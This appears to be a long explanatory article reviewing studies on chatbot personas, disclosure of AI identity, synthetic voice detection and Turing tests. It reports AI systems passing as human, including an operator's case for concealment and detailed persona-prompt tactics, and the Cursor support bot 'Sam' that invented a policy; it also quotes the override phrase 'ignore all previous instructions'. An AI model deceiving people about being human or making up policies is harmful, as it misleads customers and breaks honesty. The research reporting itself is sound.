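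The average also hid differences between countries. In Brazil, people who talked to the humanlike chatbot said they trusted it more, and they were more willing to use it again and to see it as a friend. In Japan, the version with a human name, emoji and informal tone, but without the extra warmth, lowered all three. The researchers suggest that Japanese users may be more familiar with humanlike machines and so notice sooner when one seems insincere. This is a guess, and because each version had only about 100 participants per country, the researchers treat the national results as exploratory. Even so, a company would be unwise to assume that a persona tested in Brazil will have the same effect in Japan.

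Ratings of the chatbot differed between countries even before the researchers changed anything. In the first experiment, people in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil rated its humanlikeness 3.98 out of five on average, compared with 3.29 in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea.

Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger (2026) found a similar gap between liking and trust. In *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*, 868 people in Germany asked a chatbot about brain–computer interfaces. Half talked to "Kai", which had a human portrait and a warm manner, and the others to "InfoBot", which had a picture of a chip and gave brief, factual answers. People felt more personally connected to Kai, by 0.54 points on a seven-point scale, but trusted it no more than InfoBot. Since the name, picture and manner changed together, the experiment can't show which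 of them strengthened the connection.

Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, offer a plausible reason why humanlikeness and trust diverge. They instructed a chatbot to be more or less warm and more or less competent, and 58 people, who knew it was an AI, rated the combinations on seven-point scales. The warmest version scored 1.3 points higher than the coldest on humanlikeness and 0.6 points higher on trust. The most competent version scored 2.3 points higher than the least competent on trust, with no significant difference in humanlikeness. The experiment did not test names. If a human name works in the same way as a friendly manner, calling a chatbot Emma would probably make it seem more like a person but do much less for trust, which depends more on whether it can find a customer's parcel.

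A voice may affect trust more than a name does. Cohn and colleagues (2024), in *Believing Anthropomorphism*, gave 2,165 Americans answers from a simulated language model, either as text or as text with speech. With speech, participants found the system more humanlike and its information more accurate. The researchers also varied whether the system called itself "I" or "the system". Using "I" made the answers seem more accurate and less risky, but in only one of the contexts they tested.

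### What an operator loses by disclosing

The participants in these experiments mostly knew that they were dealing with an AI. Researchers have to vary the disclosure to find out what an operator gains if people don't know.

The best-known result comes from *Machines versus Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019), which studied scripted sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company. Chatbots that did not identify themselves as chatbots sold as much as proficient employees and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When the chatbot disclosed what it was at the start of the call, purchases fell by more than 79.7%. Customers who knew they were talking to a chatbot were curt and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

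The loss was smaller when customers had experience with AI and when the disclosure came later in the process. An operator that has to disclose therefore has a reason to delay doing so as long as possible.

In the same year, Fatimah Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues published *Behavioural Evidence for a Transparency–Efficiency Tradeoff in Human–Machine Cooperation*. Their participants repeatedly played a game in which two players do best together if both cooperate, but each is tempted to cheat. The other player was either a human or a bot, and the researchers sometimes lied about which. Bots that passed for humans were better than real humans at getting people to cooperate. The bots lost this advantage when participants knew they were bots, even though they played just as cooperatively.

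Xu, Dai and Yan (2026), in *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, tested disclosure at YunYou Freight, a Chinese platform that uses a voice chatbot to offer loads to truck drivers by phone. They randomly assigned 11,000 drivers to six versions of the call. In the ordinary version, the chatbot introduced itself as the company's dispatcher, asked whether the driver still drove a certain route and described a load. Another version added an opening sentence in which the chatbot said it was the company's AI customer service. The other four added interjections ("mm-hmm", "super"), filler words ("that, uh"), both, or both with the disclosure.

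The full results are in the study's *Online Appendix*. In the ordinary version, roughly 85% of drivers responded to the caller and 35% showed interest in the load. The table shows differences from that version in percentage points.

| What the researchers added to the call | Drivers who responded | Drivers interested in the load |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | −11.1 | +0.8 (not significant) |
| Interjections | +5.6 | +10.1 |
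| Filler words | +7.3 | +19.7 |
| Interjections and filler words | +7.3 | +13.3 |
| Interjections, filler words and disclosure | +1.8 (not significant) | +15.0 |

When the chatbot disclosed that it was an AI, responses fell by 11 points, the result that summaries of the experiment usually lead with, but it found just as many interested drivers. The drivers who hung up on a self-declared AI may have been mostly people who would have turned the load down anyway.

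Humanlike speech made up for much, but not all, of the loss. *Making voice chatbots more effective by design*, an article from Xu's business school, UNC Kenan-Flagler, describes the benefit of humanlike speech as similar with and without disclosure, which is true of interest in the load but not of responses. Disclosure lowered responses by about 5.5 points when the chatbot used interjections and fillers, half the drop without them.

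It is harder to say why an "uh" should help a caller that has just said it is an AI. Xu and colleagues think it raises trust, and they found that drivers shared more information with the humanlike versions. Another possible explanation is that some drivers missed the disclosure. Right after it, the chatbot said "I am the dispatcher", as it did in the ordinary version, so a driver who missed one sentence over the engine noise would have heard a hesitant voice with a human job title. Responses and interest are measures of behaviour, so they don't show how many drivers still thought the caller was a person.

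YunYou Freight then adopted the humanlike speech. Among 572 drivers who received calls both before and after the change, the response rate rose by 6.8 points and interest by 12.4. There was no comparison group this time, so other changes in the business may have contributed.

In the experiments on sales and freight, disclosure changed what people knew about the caller. Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (2026), separated what people believed about who wrote the words from who had actually written them. Their 492 participants, all students in Germany, took turns answering questions about themselves with an unseen partner. Some answered small-talk questions, and others answered more personal ones, such as what they valued most in a friendship. The partner's replies came from a prepared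 set. Real students had written some, and PaLM 2, an older Google model, had written the rest in the role of fictional students.

Participants rated how close they felt to their partner by choosing one of nine pictures of two increasingly overlapping circles. When everyone believed the partner was human, closeness after the personal questions averaged 4.48 with the AI's answers and 3.85 with the real students' answers. The AI's answers contained more talk about self, feelings and relationships, which probably explains the difference. After small talk, the AI had no such advantage.

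Labelling the partner as an AI reduced closeness from 4.17 to 3.72, averaged over both kinds of author. Participants who saw this label also wrote less, about 182 words instead of 198. They had read the same replies as everyone else, so only the label can account for the difference. Even so, people who believed they were talking to an AI felt closer to their partner at the end than at the beginning.

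The paper's full title adds that AI does better "only when labelled as human", which is a little stronger than the evidence supports. The published averages imply that the AI's and the students' answers both scored around 3.7 under the AI label, so the AI's lead almost disappeared. But the test of whether the label affected the two differently was not statistically significant, so the narrowing could be due to chance.

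Kleinert and colleagues had also planned to measure trust with a money game, but almost half of the participants handed over the maximum. This left too little variation to compare the groups, so the researchers dropped the measure. Their experiment is strong evidence that believing a partner is human affects closeness, but it doesn't show whether that belief affects trust.

### Whether it pays to seem human

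The findings on disclosure suggest an argument that an operator could make for keeping quiet:

1. People are less willing to answer, buy from or open up to an AI when they know that it is one.
2. Many of them won't find out unless the operator tells them.
3. The operator keeps what it gains from their mistake.
4. The expected loss from being found out is smaller than that gain.

If all four are true, a business that cares only about profit will leave out the disclosure and choose a name like Emma. But even if hardly anyone can recognise an AI by its voice or writing, the rest of the argument doesn't hold everywhere.

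Whether disclosure makes people less willing depends on what the operator wants from them, so YunYou Freight's R and H in the inequality R > H − qF differ by goal. Among drivers whose call included interjections and fillers, about 487 in 1,000 were interested in the load when the chatbot did not disclose that it was AI, and 504 in 1,000 when it did, a difference small enough to be chance. On those figures, a company that earns its money from loads gains nothing by concealing this. But if a company needed people to stay on the line, perhaps for a survey, it would lose about 55 in 1,000 of them by disclosing.

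Luo and colleagues' sales calls are the strongest evidence for not disclosing that a caller is an AI, but their experiment and the one at YunYou Freight both took place before most people had used a chatbot like ChatGPT. If experience with AI softens the reaction to disclosure, as Luo and colleagues found, the loss in sales today may be well below 80%. It has probably not disappeared, since Kleinert and colleagues still found a penalty among students in the spring of 2024.

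Much of the benefit a business can get from a human name remains when people know they are dealing with an AI. Hermann and Alberhasky's participants took advice from an AI called Alex, and Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' participants, who had been told they were writing to a chatbot, sent more messages when it had a human name and manner. A shop could therefore keep the name Emma, state clearly above the chat that Emma is an AI, and still get much of the benefit. This makes the commercial case for a humanlike assistant stronger than the case for one that passes as human.

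In some settings a business may do better by stressing that its AI is a machine. Silva Luna and colleagues ran another experiment in which 862 people in Germany read a news article about a medical chatbot. Some versions described the chatbot as precise and objective, some as warm and empathetic, and some as neither. Among readers whose article focused on the risks of AI, the machine-like description raised trust by 0.48 points on a seven-point scale compared with the neutral one. The humanlike description raised it by 0.28 points, but this effect was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

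That result is limited as an argument against human names, because the experiment varied adjectives, not names, and people read about the chatbot without using it. The advantage of the machine-like description also vanished when the article stressed the benefits of AI. The result is still a reason to doubt that warmth always attracts customers. Someone worried about a diagnosis may prefer a system that sounds like a measuring instrument, and a company serving such people could call its product "InfoBot" for purely commercial reasons.

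Experiments rarely show what customers do when they find out that a seemingly human agent is an AI, because researchers explain the deception to participants afterwards and the participants have no subscription to cancel. A real case from April 2025 gives some idea. Users of Cursor, an AI programming tool, noticed that it logged them out when they switched between computers. One wrote to customer support and got a reply from "Sam" saying that a new policy allowed only one device per subscription. Sam was an AI, and there was no such policy. Some customers announced online that they had cancelled. A co-founder apologised, and the company said it would label AI-written support emails in future.

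Most of the anger was about the invented policy, so the case can't show how much harm the human name did. But the name did make the mistake worse in one way. A customer who knows an AI wrote an email may check a surprising claim before acting on it, whereas a claim from a member of staff sounds like the company's official position.

The risk of losing customers can deter a shop from passing its chatbot off as human, much as a fine would. If the deception earns the shop one extra euro per chat, and each customer who finds out takes 200 euros of future profit elsewhere, the shop loses money once more than one chat in 200 ends in discovery. A telephone seller who calls each stranger only once has no future profit at stake, so this risk doesn't deter them.

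## Whether a voice still gives a machine away

When a caller doesn't disclose whether they are an AI, the person who answers has to judge by the voice and the words. For a long time the voice was enough, because synthetic speech had a flat, buzzing sound that few people could mistake for a human. The sound was unintended, and engineers spent decades trying to get rid of it. They have largely succeeded.

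### Why machines used to sound robotic

Until the late 1990s, a typical speech program stored one recorded example of each transition between two sounds and adjusted its length and pitch to fit each sentence. The next generation of programs searched tens of hours of one speaker's recordings for pieces that already fitted, and joined them. The results were good enough for automated phone lines, and later for the first voices of Siri and Alexa, but a bad join was still easy to hear.

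A rival method learned from recordings and generated the sound itself. Simon King, a speech researcher at the University of Edinburgh, illustrates one of its problems in *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2026) with the sentence "I like apples". A speaker can stress any one of the three words, and the text doesn't show which. A program that averages many recordings stresses all three a little, which no human would do. Averaging the pitch flattens the melody of the sentence, and averaging the mix of frequencies makes the voice muffled or buzzy. These programs also rebuilt the sound from a small set of numbers that held too little information to restore a natural voice.

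The robotic sound was therefore a clue that a voice came from a machine, but it was never an agreed way to label machine voices. Film-makers did not treat it as a rule either: HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, had an actor's ordinary voice, as a UC Davis podcast notes. The spelling toy Speak & Spell, by contrast, did sound like a robot.

Newer models learn the whole range of ways people say a sentence and pick one at random instead of averaging them, so the stress falls on "apples" one time and on "like" another. The latest ones work much like the language models behind chatbots. They turn speech into a series of small units and predict each unit from those before it, after training on tens of thousands of hours of recordings, many from podcasts and videos.

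The random choice causes its own mistakes, such as an accent that changes mid-sentence. Some recent systems also lack the careful text preparation of older ones, which can lead to errors such as King's example of "Wed 1st" being read aloud as "wed first". Such a slip is good evidence of a machine, but slips are only occasional, so their absence from a call is very weak evidence of a human.

### Google Duplex

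The change became a public issue on 8 May 2018, when Google played recordings of its Duplex system at its developer conference. Duplex phoned a hair salon and a restaurant to make bookings. It replied "Mm-hmm" when the salon's receptionist asked for a moment, and the people who answered the two calls did not seem to realise they were talking to software.

In *Google Duplex* (2018), Leviathan and Matias, two of the Google engineers responsible for the system, gave practical reasons for its "hmm"s and "uh"s. The sounds covered awkward joins between pieces of speech and filled the wait while the system processed, much as people use them while gathering their thoughts. Google's user studies also found that they made conversations sound more familiar and natural. Duplex could reply to a simple "hello?" in under a tenth of a second, but the engineers sometimes added a delay after a complicated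 sentence because an instant answer would have seemed odd.

Montgomery's *Google Says Its Human-Sounding Robot Will Identify Itself On Phone Calls* reports that the audience cheered, while the technology critic Zeynep Tufekci called the demonstration "horrifying" and accused Google of adding the hesitations to deceive the person on the other end. Both accounts of the "uh" can be true, because it signaled to the receptionist that an answer was coming and also made her more likely to believe that a person was thinking. Google's reasons for adding it don't change what she could conclude from it.

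Two days after the demonstration, Simon Willison's Weblog (2018) quoted the writer Stewart Brand: "The synthetic voice of synthetic intelligence should sound synthetic." In Fortune's *Google Should Have Thought About Duplex's Ethical Issues Before Showing It Off*, Meyer (2018) complained that the company had been late to recognise the problem. A writer in Scientific American thought the fears were overblown, because Google had to program Duplex separately for each kind of call and it could not phone a dentist. The writer described Duplex fairly, but the limitation did not last, since businesses can now connect a general-purpose language model to a phone line.

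Google soon promised to build in disclosure but didn't say whether the criticism had prompted the decision. By late June, when Google began public testing, the caller ID read "Google Assistant" and the voice identified itself at the start of the call, according to SiliconANGLE (2018). The voice still sounded as humanlike as before.

### How well listeners tell voices apart

Mai, Bray and colleagues (2023) found in *Warning* that 529 listeners to English and Mandarin recordings spotted synthetic speech 73% of the time. Playing them examples beforehand helped only slightly. The synthetic voices in that study are now several generations old.

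Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, tested newer AI voices in October 2024. They recorded 40 real people reading a sentence and made two kinds of AI voice with tools from ElevenLabs. Generic voices matched a real speaker only in sex, accent and rough age. Clones imitated a particular speaker and needed about four minutes of that person's speech. Fifty British listeners judged the real voices mixed with generic ones, another 50 judged them mixed with clones, and a third group of 50 heard all three kinds.

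The last column of the table treats a listener's verdict of "AI" as a sign and gives its likelihood ratio, calculated from the percentages.

| What the group heard | Real voices judged human | AI voices judged human | Likelihood ratio of the verdict "AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real and generic | 81% | 41% | 3.1 |
| Real and clones | 62% | 58% | 1.1 |
| All three: generic against real | 72% | 39% | 2.2 |
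| All three: clones against real | 72% | 70% | 1.1 |

If 30% of callers were AIs with generic voices, a verdict of "AI" from a listener in the first group would raise the chance that a caller was an AI from 30% to 57%. If the AIs had cloned voices instead, the same verdict from a listener in the second group would raise it only to 32%. Sensitivity (d′) was 1.30 in the first group. In the second group it was 0.10, which is too close to zero to rule out guessing.

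The first two groups heard the same real recordings, but the second judged far fewer of them human. Listeners seem to judge a voice partly by comparing it with the other voices they hear, so a percentage from one experiment may not apply to another experiment or to a phone call.

The headline of Queen Mary University of London's press release about the study, *AI voices are now indistinguishable from real human voices*, fits the clones but not the generic voices. This difference matters less in practice because a shop that wants a convincing Emma can clone a willing employee's voice. Nadine Lavan, who co-led the research, said making the clones took minimal expertise and almost no money.

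The experiment may also have made the task harder than it would be on the phone, because the researchers removed breaths, clicks and hesitations from every recording, real or synthetic, and each voice read only one sentence. Listeners did somewhat better in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025). They identified AI voices as AI about 60% of the time and, according to Lavan and colleagues, judged 67% of the real voices human, which gives a d′ of about 0.7. They were much worse at noticing that a clone was not the person it imitated, and judged the two to be the same speaker about 80% of the time.

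What people listen to also makes a large difference. San Segundo, López-Jareño and colleagues (2025), in *Human perception of audio deepfakes*, played 80 clips to 28 Spanish and 26 Japanese listeners. Half were real and half were clones speaking the same words. Some came from audiobooks and others from interviews with celebrities, and each listener heard both languages. Overall, listeners were right 59% of the time, but that average hides a wide range:

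| Listeners and clips | Real voices judged real | Clones judged artificial | Approximate d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish listeners, Spanish interviews | 78% | 71% | 1.3 |
| Japanese listeners, Japanese interviews | 80% | 49% | 0.8 |
| Japanese listeners, Spanish audiobooks | 66% | 37% | 0.1 |

The d′ values are rough because they are calculated from group averages, but they suggest that Spanish speakers had a real ability to pick out clones in unscripted Spanish, while Japanese speakers listening to read Spanish had almost none. A scripted call in a language the listener speaks badly is probably about the hardest case.

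Spanish listeners may also have had an advantage over most customers, since 39% of them had some training in linguistics. Regional accents helped too, and all six comments that mentioned one came with a correct answer. One listener, for example, knew that a celebrity spoke Andalusian Spanish and noticed that the clone had a Castilian accent. This clue works only for people who know how the speaker should sound.

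### Scam calls, and what "below chance" means

In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) used the openings of scam calls instead of neutral sentences. In one, a caller claiming to be from "your tax office" asks for an account number and PIN. Two American men and two AI voices read four such scripts, once calmly and once urgently, and 22 Americans judged the 16 clips. The most common answer was "human" for six of the eight AI clips and "AI" for five of the eight human clips, with a tie on one of the other three human clips.

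Listeners gave the correct answer 37.5% of the time. They could also answer "unsure", which the researchers counted as wrong, so someone picking among the three answers at random would have been right a third of the time. The researchers therefore go too far in describing the result as worse than chance. Sometimes fewer than half the listeners chose the most common answer. A better summary is d′, a measure of how well listeners could tell the voices apart, which was close to zero.

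The result also depends heavily on how the only two human speakers happened to sound. The two men had to read every "uh" and "um" from a script, which is hard to do naturally and may be one reason people took them for machines. Call-centre workers who read from a script have similar difficulty sounding natural.

Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026) report a second result below chance in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*. They asked 47 people to mark the parts of a recording that sounded fake, and scored each fifth of a second separately. A listener who marked only the strangest-sounding two seconds of a fully synthetic ten-second clip would score about 20%, despite having correctly suspected the clip. The low score is therefore weak evidence that listeners noticed nothing. Listeners also rated real and synthetic voices differently on how mechanical or expressive they sounded, so they may have heard more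 than they marked.

Participants in all these experiments were told that some voices might be artificial, or were asked to look for fakes. Someone answering an ordinary call has no such warning, and *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) lists advance information among the things that affect whether people recognise synthetic speech. But a real call lasts longer than ten seconds, and the person can interrupt, change the subject or ask a question. Experiments with recorded clips can't measure how much that helps.

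### Why hesitation and breathing mislead

When San Segundo and colleagues asked listeners to explain their answers, Spanish speakers mentioned intonation 130 times, pauses 66 times and hesitation 34 times. Both groups often mentioned breathing, and they treated breaths, laughter and stumbles as signs of a human speaker. Bhatti and colleagues' listeners reasoned similarly. One who mistook an AI voice for a human said it "sounded very natural and had imperfections". Another judged a real man's voice to be AI because it was "monotone and too flawless".

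This reasoning was sound when old phone systems didn't say "um", because the word was then good evidence of a person. But an operator can now type it into a script, as Bhatti and colleagues did, and the synthetic voice will say it. YunYou Freight adopted such hesitations for its calls to drivers. As more AIs hesitate like people, an "um" becomes weaker evidence that the speaker is human.

Newsreaders, actors and experienced sales staff speak fluently because they have practised, and a good microphone makes them sound even cleaner. Listeners who take polish for a sign of AI will wrongly accuse these people of being machines more often than they accuse others.

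Background noise was a better clue in the Spanish and Japanese experiment. A few listeners noticed a pop in the microphone or a sound in the room and correctly judged those clips real. This worked because the researchers hadn't added any noise to the clones. An operator can make Emma sound as if she works in a busy office by playing a recording of one behind her voice.

### A proposal to make machines sound robotic again

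If a voice no longer gives a machine away, the makers of AI voices could deliberately mark it as artificial. In *AIs and Robots Should Sound Robotic* (Schneier on Security, 2025), the security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Barath Raghavan propose that all talking AIs and robots use a ring modulator. The BBC used this effect in the 1960s on the voices of the human actors who played the Daleks, the villains of *Doctor Who*.

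A ring modulator multiplies a sound by a steady tone called the carrier. Multiplying two pure tones gives two new ones, one at the difference between their frequencies and one at the sum. For a tone of 200 hertz (200 vibrations a second) and a carrier of 50 hertz, with *t* as the time in seconds:

cos(2π · 200*t*) × cos(2π · 50*t*) = ½ cos(2π · 150*t*) + ½ cos(2π · 250*t*)

Tones of 150 and 250 Hz, each half as strong, replace the 200 Hz tone. A voice with a pitch of 200 Hz also contains overtones at 400, 600 and 800 Hz, which split in the same way, so 400 Hz becomes 350 and 450 Hz. The overtones of an ordinary voice are whole multiples of its pitch, but none of the new tones is a multiple of 200 Hz. The result is a harsh, fluttering sound that a human throat doesn't normally make.

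Schneier and Raghavan suggest a standard carrier frequency of 30 to 80 Hz and a strength of at least 20%. If 20% means the modulated sound makes up a fifth of the mix, the 200 Hz tone keeps 80% of its strength and the two new tones have 10% each. The voice is then still recognisable but sounds rougher.

They prefer this to a spoken label because AI speech turns up in so many forms, and they want a mark that works in any language and in a clip only a second long. A sentence at the start of a call doesn't help someone who doesn't speak the language, or someone who hears only ten seconds from the middle of the call on social media. A 30 Hz flutter repeats 30 times a second, so even a short clip contains plenty of it. It would also help most with speech in a foreign language, where San Segundo and colleagues' listeners did worst.

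The two authors add that the effect is easy to compute in real time, leaves the words intelligible and already means "robot" to most people. They made their samples with a 50-line program that an AI wrote for them. But they did not report a listening test, and readers who commented on the essay disagreed about what they heard. Several thought the samples sounded like a bad connection or a heavily compressed audiobook. If many listeners heard it that way, they would have trouble telling an AI from a person on a poor phone line. A stronger effect would be easier to recognise but less pleasant, and one reader already found the milder kind grating.

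Hearing loss makes that choice harder. A reader with slightly impaired hearing found the strongest sample almost too garbled to understand. One comment proves little, but it contradicts the claim that the words stay intelligible. Older customers who rely on the phone are also among the people a mark ought to protect. Researchers could easily settle the question by testing several settings on people with and without hearing loss.

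Music is a more awkward case. If an AI sings the note A at 440 Hz, a 50 Hz carrier adds tones at 390 and 490 Hz, close to G and B. For the C above, it adds tones at 473 and 573 Hz, which fall between the notes of the scale. The added tones would be out of tune for much of a song. Human musicians also use ring modulators, so the sound wouldn't reliably indicate an AI in a song. A rule could exempt singing, but it would need to define whether a spoken verse over a beat counts.

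The mark is also easy to remove. At a strength of 20%, the modulator in effect multiplies the voice by a number that varies between 0.6 and 1. Because that number never reaches zero, a program that knows the carrier's frequency and timing can divide by it and recover the original almost perfectly. If the frequency were standard, the program would only have to find the timing. Most scammers wouldn't need to remove the mark, since they could use software that never added it.

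Schneier and Raghavan expect scammers to ignore the proposal. They argue that most AI speech will come from the voice services of large companies, and that marking it would still be worthwhile. This is reasonable for calls from shops, banks and delivery firms, which have reputations to protect. Marking does less for a grandmother who gets a call from a supposed grandson in trouble. She might even trust an unmarked voice more once she is used to hearing marked ones.

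Honest companies may also hesitate to adopt a harsh voice. The freight company's experience suggests that a humanlike voice can bring in a lot of business, and that an operator that adopted a harsh one alone would lose customers to its rivals. A pleasant but recognisably artificial voice might lose fewer. Before Lavan and colleagues told their listeners that any voices were synthetic, they asked how trustworthy each one sounded. The generic AI voices scored 57.9 out of 100 and the real ones 53.8, although the same listeners later found the generic voices less human. But those listeners judged the generic voices human 41% of the time, so such a voice would be a much weaker mark of a machine than a ring modulator.

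The most serious objection concerns people who speak through a synthetic voice because they have lost their own. King traces the term "voice cloning" to work, including his own, on voices for people with motor neurone disease, which gradually takes away speech. In *The tongue may not move, but the voice will*, doctors cloned the voices of 26 patients with oral cancer before major surgery on the tongue. When a patient types a message to her daughter and the clone reads it aloud, she has chosen every word herself. A ring modulator would make her sound like a robot to her own family, and strangers on the phone might hang up.

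The fair rule would require marking speech only when an AI chose the words, not when a person did. But a voice service receives only text and often can't tell who wrote it. The service could turn off the marking for patients who ask, as long as it doesn't require medical proof before letting someone phone a bank in her own voice. Without that proof, though, a scammer can ask for the same exemption.

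## Whether persona and writing style give a machine away

A customer in a text chat hears no voice and can judge only what Emma types. The shop controls that with a persona prompt, the part of the standing instructions that describes who the system should be and how it should write.

If the shop wanted Emma to pass for an employee, it might write in the prompt that she is 26, lives in Leeds and plays five-a-side football on Thursdays. It would probably also instruct the model to send short messages with few capital letters, leave off the last full stop, write "tbh" now and then, and admit when it doesn't know something. The biography helps the model answer personal questions consistently, and the writing habits replace its usual tidy, thorough paragraphs, which many people now associate with chatbots.

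Giving the model more knowledge would do much less to make Emma seem human, because people already expect machines to know a lot. A helpdesk worker who could explain Peruvian customs law would seem more like a machine than one who couldn't.

### The Turing test with and without a persona

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a human and a machine and has to say which is which. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) ran this test with 126 psychology students at UC San Diego and 158 people recruited online. Each judge knew that one partner was human and the other an AI, chatted with both at once on a split screen for up to five minutes, and then decided which was human. Participants took turns as the judge and the human partner over 1,023 games.

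All the language models were told to convince the judge that they were human. They also got useful facts, such as how the game's screen looked, recent news and, in the student games, which psychology courses were offered. The persona prompt added a character, an introverted 19-year-old who knows internet culture and uses slang. Since the models had these facts with or without the persona, the difference between the two conditions shows what the character and style contributed.

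The table shows how often judges picked the AI as the human.

| AI system | Student judges | Online judges | All judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The persona doubled GPT-4.5's score. Without one, GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s. Some judges picked ELIZA as the human because it didn't behave like the AIs they knew, and one wrote, "I don't think AI would be so rude." In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the models can appear humanlike but may be less able to work out how to do so on their own.

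A score of 50% would mean that judges couldn't tell the AI from a human. GPT-4.5 with a persona scored 73%, so judges weren't just guessing. A judge who reversed every verdict would have been right in 73% of those games. Jones and Bergen suggest that judges compare each partner with their own idea of how a human chats, and that GPT-4.5 fitted that idea better than most of the real people did. The real people had no character to play, and the researchers note that they might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they had been given the same instruction to act like an introverted 19-year-old.

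Students were harder to fool than online participants, perhaps because they could ask about campus slang or lunch spots. Even so, they usually picked GPT-4.5 with a persona, rather than a fellow student, as the human.

Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen repeated the test with 205 new participants and 15-minute games. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so the researchers used GPT-5 instead. Both GPT-5 and LLaMa-3.1 had the persona. Judges picked GPT-5 as the human in 59% of games, LLaMa-3.1 in 56% and ELIZA in 17%. Judges who exchanged more messages were no more accurate.

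Newer models are more capable than all of these. An operator today can probably do at least as well with a good persona prompt, but GPT-4o's score shows that a capable model doesn't automatically seem human.

Language is not much of an obstacle either. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) predicted that a model would have more trouble passing as a Finn in Finnish surroundings. In 36 games, judges ended up right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times. The sample is small, but it gives no sign that the judges could tell the model from a human.

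People also make this mistake when they aren't playing a game. In *Message Humanness as a Predictor of AI's Perception as Human*, 31 of 92 people who had talked to a health chatbot called HeartBot said it was human. These 31 also rated its messages as more humanlike than the others did. Humanlike messages may have misled them, or they may have given those ratings because they already thought a person was writing.

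### What judges look for

Judges made small talk in 61% of Jones and Bergen's shorter games and asked about opinions, feelings or experiences in 50%. Only 12% of the games included the questions about knowledge or reasoning that Turing had imagined. In 19%, the judge asked directly whether the partner was human.

Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful. Models can describe falling in love or feeling the wind on one's face because they learn from a lot of writing about both. Judges did best when they typed something bizarre, such as random letters, or a command such as "ignore all previous instructions", which people use to make a model abandon its prompt. Few judges tried these approaches, and those who did may have been better judges anyway.

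When judges explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned writing style (27%) and the flow of the conversation (23%). Their verdicts were more accurate when they noticed how a partner handled questions, or judged a partner human for not knowing something any AI should know. A persona prompt can remove the second clue by telling the model to act ignorant.

Hasan, Zhao and Hoque (2026), in *HAL*, looked for signs that the judges might have missed. For 557 games in which both conversations were long enough to analyse, they had GPT-5 rate each partner on statements such as "Uses lowercase texting style". A simple weighted formula using 16 of these ratings correctly identified partners as human or AI 77% of the time.

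Brief, casual replies were by far the strongest sign of a human, followed by typos and careless punctuation. Slang, emojis and playful humour were weak signs of an AI. The models were told to use slang in their persona prompt, so they may have used more of it than real students do. These weights come from one set of games with a few older models, and another prompt could easily change them.

A published list of such signs also helps anyone who wants to pass an AI off as human. Hasan and colleagues used their list to train models to write more like humans. When people then compared chatbots, they found a trained one humanlike more often.

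Software can do better than this formula. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) gave the same 557 pairs of conversations to several programs. GPTZero, a commercial AI detector, picked the human in 89% of pairs, compared with 55% for the original judges. GPTZero relies on how predictable each word is to a language model, because AI-written text tends to be more predictable than human writing.

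Human judges were right in 69% of pairs when the AI had no persona and in 40% when it had one. The accuracy of Claude Opus 4.6, a language model that judged the conversations by reading them, fell from 96% to 59%, while GPTZero's stayed about the same. GPTZero did badly only against ELIZA, which Claude Opus 4.6 identified every time. ELIZA follows simple rules, and its text is unlike a language model's.

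Customers would find it harder to check Emma this way, because they have no second conversation for comparison. GPTZero was 77% accurate when it classified conversations one at a time.

### The cues people use and the cues that work

Judges in a Turing test know that an AI is present, but the 786 participants in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (Yan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) were not told this. They were placed in groups of three, some all human and others with one or two AIs. Each group had a ten-minute text discussion to rank survival equipment, debate a moral dilemma about self-driving cars or invent a film plot.

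The humans and the AIs all had ordinary names such as Kevin or Bob, so names didn't help to tell them apart. The AIs were instructed to use casual language and contractions, and to make occasional mistakes and self-corrections. The software also varied the timing of their posts so that they wouldn't answer at machine speed.

After the discussion, participants said whether each teammate was human or AI, or that they weren't sure. Of the 685 judgments about AIs, 31.7% were "AI". So were 27.6% of the 887 judgments about humans. Those are the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, which give a sensitivity of

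d′ = z(0.317) − z(0.276) = −0.476 − (−0.595) ≈ 0.12.

Yan and colleagues report a sensitivity of 0.117, after a small standard correction to the rates, with a margin of error that includes zero. The formula counts "not sure" as a failure to say "AI", but leaving those answers out gives almost the same result. The sensitivity of 0.117 is close to the 0.10 found for listeners with cloned voices.

Participants gave the verdict "AI" in 31.7% of their judgments about AIs and 27.6% of their judgments about real people, a likelihood ratio of 1.15. If 30% of the accounts in a channel were AIs, one such verdict about an account would raise the chance that it was an AI only to 33%. The wrong accusations also matter a good deal to the people accused.

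Yan and colleagues then tested whether the conversations contained useful evidence of who was the AI. They trained a simple statistical model on features such as word choice and reply times, and tested it on groups it hadn't seen. In 149 groups of two humans and one AI, it picked out the AI 95.3% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. It did just as well without the reply times.

The table compares what influenced participants with what distinguished the AIs in the mixed groups.

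| Feature of a teammate's messages | Effect on participants | What it indicated |
|---|---|---|
| Slower replies | More likely to say "human" | Nothing reliable |
| More conversational wording | More likely to say "human" | AI |
| Fewer function words, such as "the" and "of" | No clear effect | AI |
| More varied vocabulary | No clear effect | AI |
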